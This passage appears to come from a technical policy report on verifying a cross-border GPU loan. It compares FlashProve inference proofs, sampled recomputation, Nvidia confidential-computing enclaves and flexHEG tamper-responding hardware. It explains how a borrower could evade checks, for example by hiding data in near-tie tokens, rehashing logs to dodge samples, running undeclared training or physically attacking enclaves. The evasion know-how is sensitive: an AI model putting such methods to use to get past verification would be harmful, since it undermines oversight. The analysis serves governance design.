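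Proving took 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, though the ratio depends heavily on the baseline. The team compared FlashProve with vLLM, a common program for serving models, running Maverick on eight H100s. As 孙 explains, the team counted only the time vLLM spent reading the requests. Writing an answer usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, because GPUs read a prompt in bulk but write an answer one token at a time. FlashProve runs after the answer is finished and can process it in bulk, like the prompt, so the ratio would probably be lower for a service that writes long answers.

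Other choices make the system look faster than it is. The headline speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the request, although each proof in the main test confirmed only one output token. When the team checked whole answers, the rate was about 39 answer tokens per second. The GPU comparison also leaves out the 24 CPU cores and 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory that the prover uses.

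The comparison with earlier work is even weaker. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only previous proof of the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, which makes FlashProve more than 5,000 times faster. But the earlier system, VerInf, ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer, so some of that gain comes from better hardware.

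### What FlashProve cannot yet do

Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) lists several restrictions, most of which would matter in the loan. The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, but long conversations and coding sessions run to many times that. To prove one token at the end of a 100,000-token conversation in the same way, the borrower would have to prove the computation for all the text before it, which is at least 100 times as much work. FlashProve also covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the highest-scoring token, while chat services usually choose tokens partly at random.

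It also proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while GPUs normally use floating-point arithmetic. The two versions sometimes give different answers, so an honest borrower would have to serve the whole-number version or expect some proofs to fail. The lender should run its approval tests on that version, because converting the weights changes them slightly.

FlashProve's most awkward feature for the loan is that the verifier needs to see the prompt and the answer. A customer checking its own provider already has both, but a lender checking a rival would get to read every conversation it sampled. Cryptographers know how to prove statements about a committed prompt that stays hidden, but FlashProve doesn't offer this. If a later version did, the borrower could also run an agreed filter model over its prompts and prove that the filter had passed each one. That would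 make it harder to use an approved model for a forbidden purpose, though a borrower who has the filter could keep rewording a request until it passed.

### Checking the checker

A small programming mistake can make a proof system worthless. If the software omits one of the rules, a prover can make a false statement that passes every check. Earlier zero-knowledge systems have had bugs of this kind, and a state with a large stake in cheating would search for them.

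Anthropic used formal verification, writing the security argument in Lean, a language that a computer can check line by line. The team proved that FlashProve accepts honest proofs, that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of passing off a false statement, and that its proofs don't leak the weights. The argument is very long. 杨 estimates that the Lean material makes up 95 percent of the published repository, and credits Anthropic's model, Claude, with most of the work on the project.

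FlashProve comes with a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one in C++, but the Lean proof covers only the slow one. The two agreed on every test proof, though nobody has proved that they always will. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand. A cautious lender could check some of the proofs with the slow verifier. The borrower has a different worry, because the prover, which handles its weights, has no formal proof.

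### Recomputation

Rerunning a sample of the work takes less computation. The borrower logs every prompt and answer and commits to the log. The lender later picks a few entries at random. A replay machine runs the approved model on those prompts and compares its output with the log. Replaying an answer takes about as much GPU time as producing it, and often less, because the machine can process the recorded answer all at once.

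In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose a method in which the prover commits to all the intermediate results of a computation in a Merkle tree, then opens only the entries along a few randomly chosen paths through the model. On Llama-2-7B and a small image classifier, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The guarantee is weaker than a zkSNARK's, because a prover who altered only a few steps might not be caught.

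Recomputation is complicated because the same prompt often doesn't produce exactly the same numbers. One reason, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on verifying AI development, is that a GPU can get a different total when it adds the same numbers in a different order. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and stores 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two fours first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008 and stores 1,010. On a real GPU, the order can depend on how many customers the GPU is serving at that moment.

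The errors are tiny, but they matter when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores. The replay machine may then choose a different word, and everything after that word may differ too. The usual remedy is to feed the recorded answer back in and judge each token separately. The machine asks whether the approved model, given the text so far, would have produced this token or one almost tied with it. (If the service picks tokens at random, the borrower must log the random numbers as well.)

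Such a tolerance leaves some room for cheating, because a borrower can hide information in its choice between near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much in their work on weights hidden inside answers. On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, their detector cut the information an attacker could smuggle out by a factor of more than 200, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. Even so, the 10,000 GPUs at full output could leak a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 in about eight days, which is worryingly fast. A million checks of honest work would also produce about 100 false alarms, so a single mismatch can only justify a closer look.

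Engineers can reduce the problem by making the software add numbers in a fixed order. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, an American AI company, both do this in training runs. Thinking Machines estimates the overhead at about 5 percent, which seems modest for a much stricter check.

### Who controls the replay machine

The replay machine has to read the weights and the sampled conversations, so if it belongs to the lender, the borrower reveals its secrets to a rival. If the borrower owns it instead, the lender can't be sure that it runs the approved model rather than repeating the logged answers.

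Cankaya's design sends the sampled entries into a secure evaluation environment. The lender relies on it to report the result accurately in an agreed format, and the borrower relies on it to reveal nothing else. Cankaya would secure the environment with duplicate computations, cross-checks and physical monitoring, and would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. Securing this environment is easier than securing 10,000 GPUs because it can be small and slow.

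The two sides could also limit how much data leaves the environment. At one kilobit per second, a trillion weights of one byte each would take about 250 years to leak. But a page of text would take less than half a minute, so the limit protects the weights much better than it protects a ministry's prompts or a training method.

### How many answers to check

The lender doesn't need to check everything. If it checks a random fraction *f* of the answers, and *k* of them break the rules, the chance of catching at least one is

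1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

At *f* = 1%, the lender has a 1 percent chance of catching a single violation. The chance of catching at least one is 9.6 percent if there are ten violations, 63 percent if there are 100 and 95 percent if there are 300. These figures assume that a check always recognises a violation it examines. The table gives the number of violations needed for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, and the GPU time each method adds. The GPU times use FlashProve's reported figure of 70 to 95 times and assume that a replay takes as much GPU time as the original answer.

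| Share of answers checked | Violations for a 95% chance of detection | Added GPU time with proofs | Added GPU time with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 7,000–9,500% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 70–95% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 0.7–0.95% | 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | Under 0.01% | 0.0001% |

Checking 1 percent of the answers with proofs would nearly double the cost of the service. If the lent machines also had to generate the proofs, only 5,100 to 5,900 of the 10,000 GPUs would be left for customers. Checking the same answers by replaying them would occupy about 100 GPUs.

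A much smaller sample is enough to catch large-scale cheating. Suppose the 10,000 GPUs produce 200,000 answers per second, which is Sarbakysh and Moskvin's upper estimate for 500-token answers, and the borrower trains on 1 percent of the machines and invents log entries to account for them. It would need 2,000 false answers per second and would reach three million in 25 minutes, so a lender that checked one answer in a million would probably notice within the hour. At that rate, about two H100s could make all the proofs for requests short enough for FlashProve. Whoever makes the proofs has to hold the weights, so if the lender hosts the other machines, the borrower could keep those two at home.

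Sampling is less likely to catch rare violations. A borrower who asks the model one forbidden question about weapons has a 99 percent chance of escaping a 1 percent sample. By the deterrence formula, the penalty would have to exceed 100 times the gain to deter that borrower.

All these figures assume that the borrower commits to its log before it learns which entries the lender will check. Otherwise it could do the sampled work honestly and fake the rest. The lender must also choose the sample itself, at random. If the sample were derived from a hash of the log, as in Fiat–Shamir, the borrower could keep changing a trivial entry and rehashing until the sample missed all its false answers. With 100 false answers and a 1 percent sample, it would need about three attempts. (Fiat–Shamir is safe inside a zkSNARK because a false proof is so unlikely to pass that no feasible number of attempts would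 help.) If the borrower can't or won't open a chosen entry, the lender must treat that as a violation.

Checks made afterwards also come too late to prevent some harms. As 孙 points out, a user may receive a corrupted answer before anyone discovers the corruption, and nobody can take back information an answer has already leaked.

### Proofs about training

Some loans might allow training up to an agreed size. The borrower could then commit to the weights after every step and prove, for randomly chosen steps, that the new weights follow from the old ones and a committed batch of data. Researchers at the AViD workshop discussed using zero-knowledge proofs to show how much computation a training run used. Existing proof systems for large models mostly cover inference or fine-tuning that changes a small set of added weights.

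Random sampling is weaker against a hidden training run than against false answers, because the borrower may need to cheat only once rather than many times. It can train a better model in secret, swap in those weights at a single step of the declared run and continue honestly. If the lender checks 1 percent of the steps, the borrower has a 99 percent chance of escaping detection. To rule this out, the lender would need a proof of every step, which would take far more computation than the training itself at anything like FlashProve's overhead.

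### Work that nobody declared

Proofs and replays test only the entries in the borrower's log. Suppose the borrower serves customers honestly on 8,000 of the lent GPUs and trains a new model on the other 2,000 without logging the training. Every commitment still opens correctly and every sampled answer passes, because *k*, the number of false entries, is zero. 孙 notes the same limit for FlashProve: its proofs show that certain inference took place, but a company could be training other models at the same time.

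The lender might demand enough verified answers to keep all 10,000 GPUs busy, but it would need to know how fast they can run. If the borrower reports 5,000 tokens per second from each GPU, its software may be slow, or the borrower may be producing those tokens in half the time and using the other half for something else. Customer demand also falls at night, so even an honest borrower would have to explain idle GPUs. Finding undeclared work therefore requires evidence from the machines themselves, such as readings from sensors on their power supply and network cables, or tests of what their memory contains.

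The borrower could also use declared work for an undeclared purpose, because much of reinforcement learning is ordinary inference. It could run the approved model on practice problems, log and prove every answer truthfully, and send the answers to its own data centre to train the next model.

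## Secure enclaves on graphics processors

A secure enclave is a part of a computer designed to hide its contents from the machine's owner and operating system. Data arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it inside the enclave, where it can process the data at nearly full speed. The industry calls this confidential computing. Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Newer ones hold a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so they can run ordinary programs. Red Hat (2026) describes Nvidia's H100, from the Hopper generation, as the first GPU with this protection.

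Well-tuned software loses only a few percent of its speed in an enclave, far less than under FHE. But the borrower has to trust several companies, and Nvidia does not promise protection against the most determined physical attacks.

### How an enclave starts up

Every H100 contains a root key, a private key that Nvidia burns into fuses on the chip during manufacturing. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), Nvidia keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a genuine GPU.

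When the GPU starts, a small permanent program on the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. That piece then checks the next one, and so on. This process, called secure boot, prevents the GPU from running firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed. In measured boot, the chip also records a hash of each piece it loads. The hashes identify which version was loaded, since an old version can have a genuine signature and still contain a known flaw. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of this design from outside Nvidia. They explain that the GPU mixes its built-in secret with firmware hashes to create a second key, which it uses to sign reports about itself.

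A GPU relies on an ordinary processor, the CPU, to prepare its data and send it commands, so the CPU needs an enclave too. Intel and AMD sell CPUs that can run a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system never holds.

The virtual machine and the GPU next use a method called Diffie–Hellman to agree on a shared key, even though the host can read everything that passes between them. In a toy version, both sides start from the public numbers 2 and 101. The virtual machine picks a secret number, 7, calculates 2⁷ = 128, and sends the remainder after division by 101, which is 27. The GPU picks 11 and in the same way sends 28. The virtual machine then raises 28 to the 7th power, the GPU raises 27 to the 11th, and both get a remainder of 61 after dividing by 101. The host sees 27 and 28 but not the secret numbers, and with numbers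 of realistic size it can't feasibly work out the shared result.

The two sides derive their encryption keys from this shared secret. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's memory directly, so the CPU encrypts each piece of data and places it in an ordinary part of memory, called a bounce buffer. The GPU then fetches and decrypts it. Each message carries a tag that exposes tampering, and both sides count the messages so the host can't replay an old one.

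The host might still have substituted a fake GPU, so the next step is attestation. The verifier sends a fresh random number so the host can't reuse an old report. The GPU returns a signed report containing that number and 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware. The verifier checks that the certificates lead back to Nvidia, that Nvidia hasn't revoked them, and that the hashes match reference values Nvidia publishes. The CPU produces a similar report on the virtual machine and the software loaded in it.

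The owner of the weights releases the decryption key only after these checks. In the procedure described in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the enclave creates a new key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. A key server checks the attestation, then encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back, so only the enclave can decrypt it.

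### What is encrypted and what is only hard to reach

Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300, is Nvidia's successor to Hopper. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Blackwell's protection differs from Hopper's mainly in the links between GPUs, called NVLink.

| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
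| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Readable, behind a firewall and inside the chip package | Same |
| GPU cores | Readable, inside the chip | Same |
| NVLink between GPUs in one server | Readable | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| Network between servers | Depends on the user's software | Same |

The weights are stored unencrypted in GPU memory nearly all the time. This memory is on separate chips next to the processor, in the same package. A firewall stops the host's software from reading it. To read it physically, an attacker would have to open the package and probe very fine wiring without destroying it.

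On Hopper, the exposed NVLink connections are an easier target. Nvidia's 2023 paper listed taps on these links among the threats that encryption would stop, but Nvidia left them unencrypted in the later eight-GPU mode to improve performance. During inference, the links carry a model's intermediate results, which a host might be able to use to reconstruct prompts.

Nvidia's next generation of GPUs, Rubin, extends protection to a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises this protection, at nearly the speed of unencrypted computing, for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. In May 2026, Red Hat still listed Rubin support as a future feature.

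### The loan with the lender as host

The 10,000 lent GPUs would fill 1,250 eight-GPU servers. DeepSeek-R1 needs 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes in eight H100s. On that hardware, the borrower would have to split the model between two servers and protect the network traffic between them. Eight B200s have more than 1,400 gigabytes, so a model of this size fits in a single server with encrypted links between its GPUs.

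The borrower encrypts the weights at home and sends the file to the lender's storage. The lender starts a confidential virtual machine on every server. Each virtual machine sends the borrower a report from its CPU and reports from its eight GPUs, and the borrower's key server checks them and releases the key. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights and loads them. Customers encrypt their prompts so that only the enclave can read them, and the enclave encrypts its answers. The lender can see the amount and timing of the traffic, but not its contents.

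The lender also holds the encrypted file of weights, so the borrower still runs the risk that someone will break the encryption years later.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the key server. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but here the provider would be the lender, who could change the access rules and decrypt the weights. A server the borrower runs at home avoids this, though the borrower must secure it and write software that checks attestations correctly. The key server could also run inside an enclave, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. Their paper cites a RAND report that effectively requires this for the most sensitive models, but many enclaves lack the permanent storage that would make it easy.

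Wherever the server sits, it must refuse enclave versions with known flaws. Otherwise the lender could start an outdated but genuine version, wait for the key to arrive, and break in.

Both sides must approve the enclave's program, because it handles the borrower's secrets on the lender's machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all parties be able to read its source code, which contains no secrets. Each side can then compile the code separately and compare the results. If the files are identical, their hash should appear in the CPU's report.

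This arrangement could also enforce the terms of the loan. The agreed program could hash the weights as it loads them, refuse any model other than the approved one, and contain no code for training. The lender could require every server to start with only that program. That would cover the undeclared work that proofs and replays miss, since the attestation describes all the software that the virtual machine starts with. The lender could also check compliance without seeing the borrower's conversations.

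However, attestation usually happens only once, at startup. A borrower who found a bug in the software could send a crafted prompt that made the enclave run other code, and the original attestation report would still look correct. The lender could do the same from outside to get at the weights. A short program with few third-party components would reduce this risk, but software for serving large models is rarely short.

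### Whom the borrower has to trust

Under FHE, the borrower trusts mathematics and its own software. If it uses an enclave instead, it depends on many more parties, and a failure by any one of them could expose the model.

| Party | What it must do | What its failure could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, as chip designer | Build no hidden access and keep no copies of root keys | The host reads GPU memory or forges reports |
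| Nvidia, as firmware signer | Sign only sound firmware | Malicious firmware passes every signature check |
| Nvidia, as operator of the attestation services | Publish correct reference hashes and revoke bad certificates | A compromised GPU appears healthy |
| Intel or AMD | Design the CPU's enclave, sign its firmware and vouch for its reports | The host reads prompts and weights before they reach the GPU |
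| Chip factories and server builders | Deliver the parts as designed | Someone plants a device or steals a key |
| Writers and compilers of the enclave's software | Leave no leaks, deliberate or accidental | The enclave gives away its own secrets |

Nvidia fills three of these roles, so none of the three is an independent check on the others. The borrower can run the attestation software itself instead of using Nvidia's online service, but it still needs Nvidia's reference hashes and lists of revoked certificates. Nertney warns that offline copies can go out of date.

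A secure GPU enclave can't make up for weak security on the CPU. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine on the CPU handles all the sensitive data before it reaches the GPU and has full power to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine has effectively defeated both enclaves. They cite a dozen papers on security flaws in Intel's and AMD's CPU enclaves. Nvidia also makes the CPUs in its Vera Rubin rack, so the borrower relies on fewer companies but relies on Nvidia even more. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, which is a problem if the borrower is China.

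### Native support and bridging

Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, is a security company that works with AI developers. Its paper with Anthropic describes two ways to bring an AI chip into an enclave.

With native support, the AI chip has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. In one version, only the AI chip can decrypt the data, and the CPU just passes along ciphertext. The borrower then doesn't need to trust the CPU's manufacturer to keep its secrets. In the other, which Nvidia uses, the CPU also has an enclave, where it decrypts the data before encrypting it again for the GPU.

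Bridging is for AI chips that lack these features. The hardware gives the CPU's enclave exclusive access to the AI chip, but data travels between them unencrypted. The paper calls this approach "not airtight". It would be a poor choice for the loan, because a lender with a probe on that link could copy the weights as they load.

The paper leaves out the links between AI chips, although large models depend on them. It also offers design principles rather than a working system, as *OpenPcc* (2026) notes in its survey of similar projects. *OpenPcc* describes the security of Google's Private AI Compute service as hard to verify, because Google publishes neither the source code nor the finished program. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not support confidential computing as of October 2025, according to elsiejang1's newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, which draws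 on an industry workshop. Google also rents out confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs.

Other chipmakers have also explored building enclaves into their chips. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, by Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, describes an enclave for chips made by the British company Graphcore. It keeps data and models encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, which is stricter than Nvidia's design, where GPU memory is unencrypted. Huawei researchers have proposed a design for the company's Ascend chips that aims to avoid trusting the host's CPU. A Chinese design like this could matter if a borrower refuses to rely on American enclaves.

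### What it costs

Running in a secure enclave barely slows arithmetic inside the GPU. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. The performance losses come from moving data and commands across encrypted links.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) traced one such loss by running a model with 9 billion weights on a B200. For each round of tokens, the CPU sent the GPU about 185 commands, and encryption added roughly 12 microseconds to each, or about 2.2 milliseconds in total. Each round took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5, which cut output by a third.

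Programmers can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent. The CPU can also prepare the next round while it waits for the last token to arrive. With such changes, the slowdown on a single GPU fell below 1 percent for typical loads.

Other groups found larger losses, partly because they used less specialised software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two small models on one GPU. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) measured training and inference. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports tests of a model with 397 billion weights.

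| Source | Hardware | Task | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | Inference, 229 billion weights, tuned software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Same | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Inference, 8 billion weights, standard software | 34–39% |
| Nvidia | B300s | Inference, 397 billion weights, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | Two Blackwell systems | Inference | 13–27% |
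| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference* | One H100 | Inference, 7 and 30 billion weights | 17.7% and 21.1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s | Fine-tuning all 31 billion weights | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Fine-tuning all 70 billion weights | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | Same two systems | Fine-tuning small added parts only | 30–32% |

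Most of these authors work for companies that sell confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting small performance losses. Nvidia advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but its published tests average about 96 percent. Verma and Drean, whose company also sells the technology, still reported some of the largest losses. They found that the delay between tokens could more than double when a server running standard software had few requests to process.

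The loss also depends on the kind of work. When Asad and Grunseid had their 229-billion-weight model generate short answers of 256 tokens, the loss rose to 14 percent, because processing a prompt requires heavy traffic between GPUs. Longer answers spread the same overhead over more tokens.

At the worst inference figure in the table, the borrower would still have the equivalent of about 6,100 of the 10,000 GPUs. Tuned software would raise that to about 9,700, compared with roughly one under FHE. An enclave also adds far less overhead than proving every answer with FlashProve.

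A large training run might lose much more than the table suggests, because all these tests ran on a single server. Gradients that travel between servers may have to pass through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted link from CPU to GPU, compared with about 50 without encryption. They say traffic between servers is harder to protect efficiently, but they did not measure it. *GPU Confidential Computing*, a blog post by mohakchugh, cites a 2025 study of training across several GPUs and gives a slowdown of 41 times as the extreme case. The slow link matters less for inference, which uses it mainly at startup. Each B200 would need 8 to 24 seconds to load its share of DeepSeek-R1, compared with about two without encryption.

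Newer hardware should help. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt data directly on the link to the CPU, without a bounce buffer, when the CPU and the software support it. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained its first support for this in February 2026.

### What outsiders could inspect

Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University wanted to know whether Nvidia's system does what the company claims. Nvidia publishes only outlines of the design and keeps most of the software closed. The team modified the open parts of the software, recorded the communication between those parts and an H100, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents.

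In one test, the researchers acted as a hostile host and tried to read the GPU's control settings. They made about 4 million reads, covering every address in the relevant region. Turning on confidential computing cut the share of reads that returned values from 8 percent to 0.02 percent, so the firewall works. But 1,042 fields were still readable, and the researchers couldn't tell what most of them were for because Nvidia doesn't document them.

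They also examined six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. The contents of commands were encrypted, but the labels around them were not. A host could see when the CPU issued commands and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them by changing the markers that show which command comes next. The time large transfers took also revealed something about their size. The signal that the GPU had finished erasing memory was unprotected, so a host could tamper with it. The team reported these problems to Nvidia.

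None of this amounts to stealing a model, but weights and prompts pass through CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, and its central parts are closed. The team saw CUDA collect encryption keys and call a standard encryption library, but had to describe the rest as "reasoned speculation". Asad and Grunseid later recorded 8.44 gigabytes passing through the library's decryption function while they copied 8.25 gigabytes from the GPU to the CPU, which suggests that bulk data is encrypted in that direction.

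Gu and colleagues also couldn't inspect the firmware inside the GPU's security processors, which check signatures, hold keys and produce the attestation reports. Their equipment did not support the multi-GPU mode, so they relied on documents alone to describe it. A borrower relying on published research would therefore know least about the parts that protect its weights.

### An attacker who holds the machine

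Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's design should resist attacks including malicious software, replayed messages, attempts to restore old firmware, and "basic physical attacks", such as a device that records traffic on the link between CPU and GPU or on the CPU's memory. Nvidia relies on Intel or AMD to protect that memory. The design does not cover "sophisticated physical attacks" or denial of service, so the lender can always cut the power. The GPU then loses its temporary keys, and the borrower loses the service but not the weights.

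Gu and colleagues give examples of the excluded physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its internal wiring or memory. They consider these attacks difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That may deter a dishonest technician at a cloud company, who has a few machines and little time. But a state that hosts 1,250 servers holding the same weights can work for months in a proper laboratory and destroy hundreds of GPUs, because it needs to succeed only once.

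The Confidential Computing Consortium, the trade body for this technology, aims to make attacks by a machine's owner not "economically or logically viable", rather than impossible. A rival government may value a leading model much more than any commercial attacker would. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical access among the risks that a user inherits from the hardware. The RAND report they cite strongly recommends enclaves for models that capable states might try to steal, but only with added protection against physical attack.

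If the machines are at the borrower's site, the enclave protects the lender's secrets instead. A lender could serve its own model there and release the key only to GPUs that pass attestation, though the borrower would have years to attack those GPUs. The enclave would not limit what else the chips do, because confidential computing is an optional mode. Nertney describes how whoever runs the server can turn it off with a command and a reset. The borrower would lose access to the lender's model but could use all 10,000 GPUs for training.

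## Enclosures and chips that enforce limits on their holder

If the borrower holds the 10,000 GPUs, it can switch off an enclave, so the lender needs limits that the borrower can't switch off. The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It adds a small "guarantee processor" that monitors and controls the AI chip, and puts both in a sealed enclosure. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the British research agency ARIA.

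David Dalrymple originally imagined chips that would enforce agreed rules entirely by themselves. They would report to nobody, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. In his 2025 talk *flexHEG*, he also ruled out any hidden channel for watching the owner. But the report, which he co-wrote, concludes that key parts of this vision are probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip can't measure malicious intent, many safety rules are too vague to program, and nobody could justify complete trust in hardware without long experience of using it. Dalrymple and his co-authors therefore expect occasional physical inspections, which require a register of chips and their owners. The need for a register matters little for the loan, since the lender already knows who has the chips.

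### The guarantee processor

In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the GPU passes through the guarantee processor or through a buffer that processor can read. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this an interlock. An early outline, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), also applies it to programs, so the GPU can't load instructions that haven't passed through the guarantee processor.

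A fairly simple rule would be enough for the loan. The guarantee processor would hash the weights as they loaded, compare the result with the signed hash of the approved model, and let through only the agreed inference program. An enclave can make the same check, but only while the borrower leaves the enclave on. With an interlock, the borrower could load work onto the GPU only by passing the check.

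The closer the interlock is to the GPU, the more data it has to handle per second. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring GPUs and 128 with the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these streams would take the equivalent of 11, 3 and 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power, respectively.

They think outside developers should start with the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. It already handles traffic between the two, often encrypts it, and can be replaced with another company's card. But traffic between GPUs in the same server doesn't pass through the card, so it would also have to read their memory. A skilled attacker might falsify those readings on their way to the card. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which protects the borrower's secrets, also blocks other companies'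 devices from reading GPU memory, so it would interfere with enforcing the lender's limits.

The guarantee processor could also recalculate a random sample of the GPU's results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power, enough to recheck roughly half a percent of the work. The samples would never leave the enclosure, so the two countries wouldn't have to agree on a separate replay machine.

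A loan that allowed training up to a set size would need a more complicated rule, because thousands of GPUs contribute to one model. Simple running totals would count some work twice. Suppose GPU A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to GPU B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two GPUs have performed only 3,000. In Petrie and Aarne's method, each message carries a separate count for every GPU that contributed, and the receiver keeps the highest count it has seen for each. With a million contributors, the list of counts would take up about 30 megabytes.

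A borrower could try to reset the operation count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as training data. One defence is to accept large outside files only if someone recorded their hashes months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ by repeated restarts would take at least 30 months.

### Who can change the rules

The rules have to be updatable, because programs have bugs and AI methods develop. A flexHEG device would accept an update only if enough authorised parties, for example three out of five, had signed it. A lender able to sign updates alone could tighten the terms whenever it liked, but if every update needed both countries' signatures, the borrower could block a security fix. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes. For instance, both governments might have to approve a new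 program, while the lender alone could adjust a limit within an agreed range.

The borrower could also choose not to install an update. To prevent this, the device could require a new licence regularly, perhaps every three months. Each licence would name the oldest software version still allowed.

That gives whoever issues the licences a lot of power. Petrie and colleagues therefore discuss a permanent fallback that nobody can revoke, such as the right to run small clusters or specific approved workloads. In the loan, the natural fallback would be serving the approved model. But if the fallback had a security flaw, the lender couldn't fix it without the borrower's cooperation.

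### Seals, resin and wire mesh

A guarantee processor is of little use if the borrower can remove it from the circuit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several levels of physical protection.

**Tamper-evident** designs, such as a numbered seal across a server's lid, let an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has opened the device, but they don't stop an attacker. Nuclear inspectors use similar seals, though attackers can reportedly defeat some Cold War designs. Cameras that film the servers around the clock provide a second record of any tampering.

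**Tamper-resistant** designs make an attack harder. In a potted module, the manufacturer embeds the circuit in hard resin, which an attacker has to remove without destroying the circuit. The resin does not detect tampering, so an attacker with enough time and spare modules can keep practising.

**Tamper-responding** designs detect an attack and act on it. Banks keep cryptographic keys in small armoured computers called hardware security modules. Some have a mesh of fine conductors around the circuit board. If a drill breaks or bridges a conductor, the mesh's electrical properties change and the module erases its keys. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines, that had the top rating under the US standard for such modules. They knew of no public break of any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM module.

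A related method derives the key from the enclosure. Tiny manufacturing differences give every mesh unique electrical properties, which the device measures to calculate its key each time it starts. Opening the enclosure changes the measurements and destroys the key, even with the power off. The calculation can take seconds, so the device also needs faster sensors while it runs.

The protection the loan needs depends on what the borrower would gain by opening a machine. Suppose inspectors check the seals on 30 randomly chosen GPUs out of 10,000. They have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one modified GPU if the borrower has modified 1,000, but only a 3 percent chance if it has modified ten. Ten unrestricted GPUs would add little to a rival's training capacity, but a single opened machine could be enough to steal the lender's model. Seals are therefore better at enforcing limits on use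 than at protecting secrets, and they work only while the borrower fears being caught.

### What happens after an alarm

Erasing the keys protects a secret model and prevents the device from signing more reports, but it may not stop the borrower from using the GPU. To enforce a limit against a borrower who no longer cares about being discovered, the device has to permanently disable the GPU before the borrower can bypass the guarantee processor.

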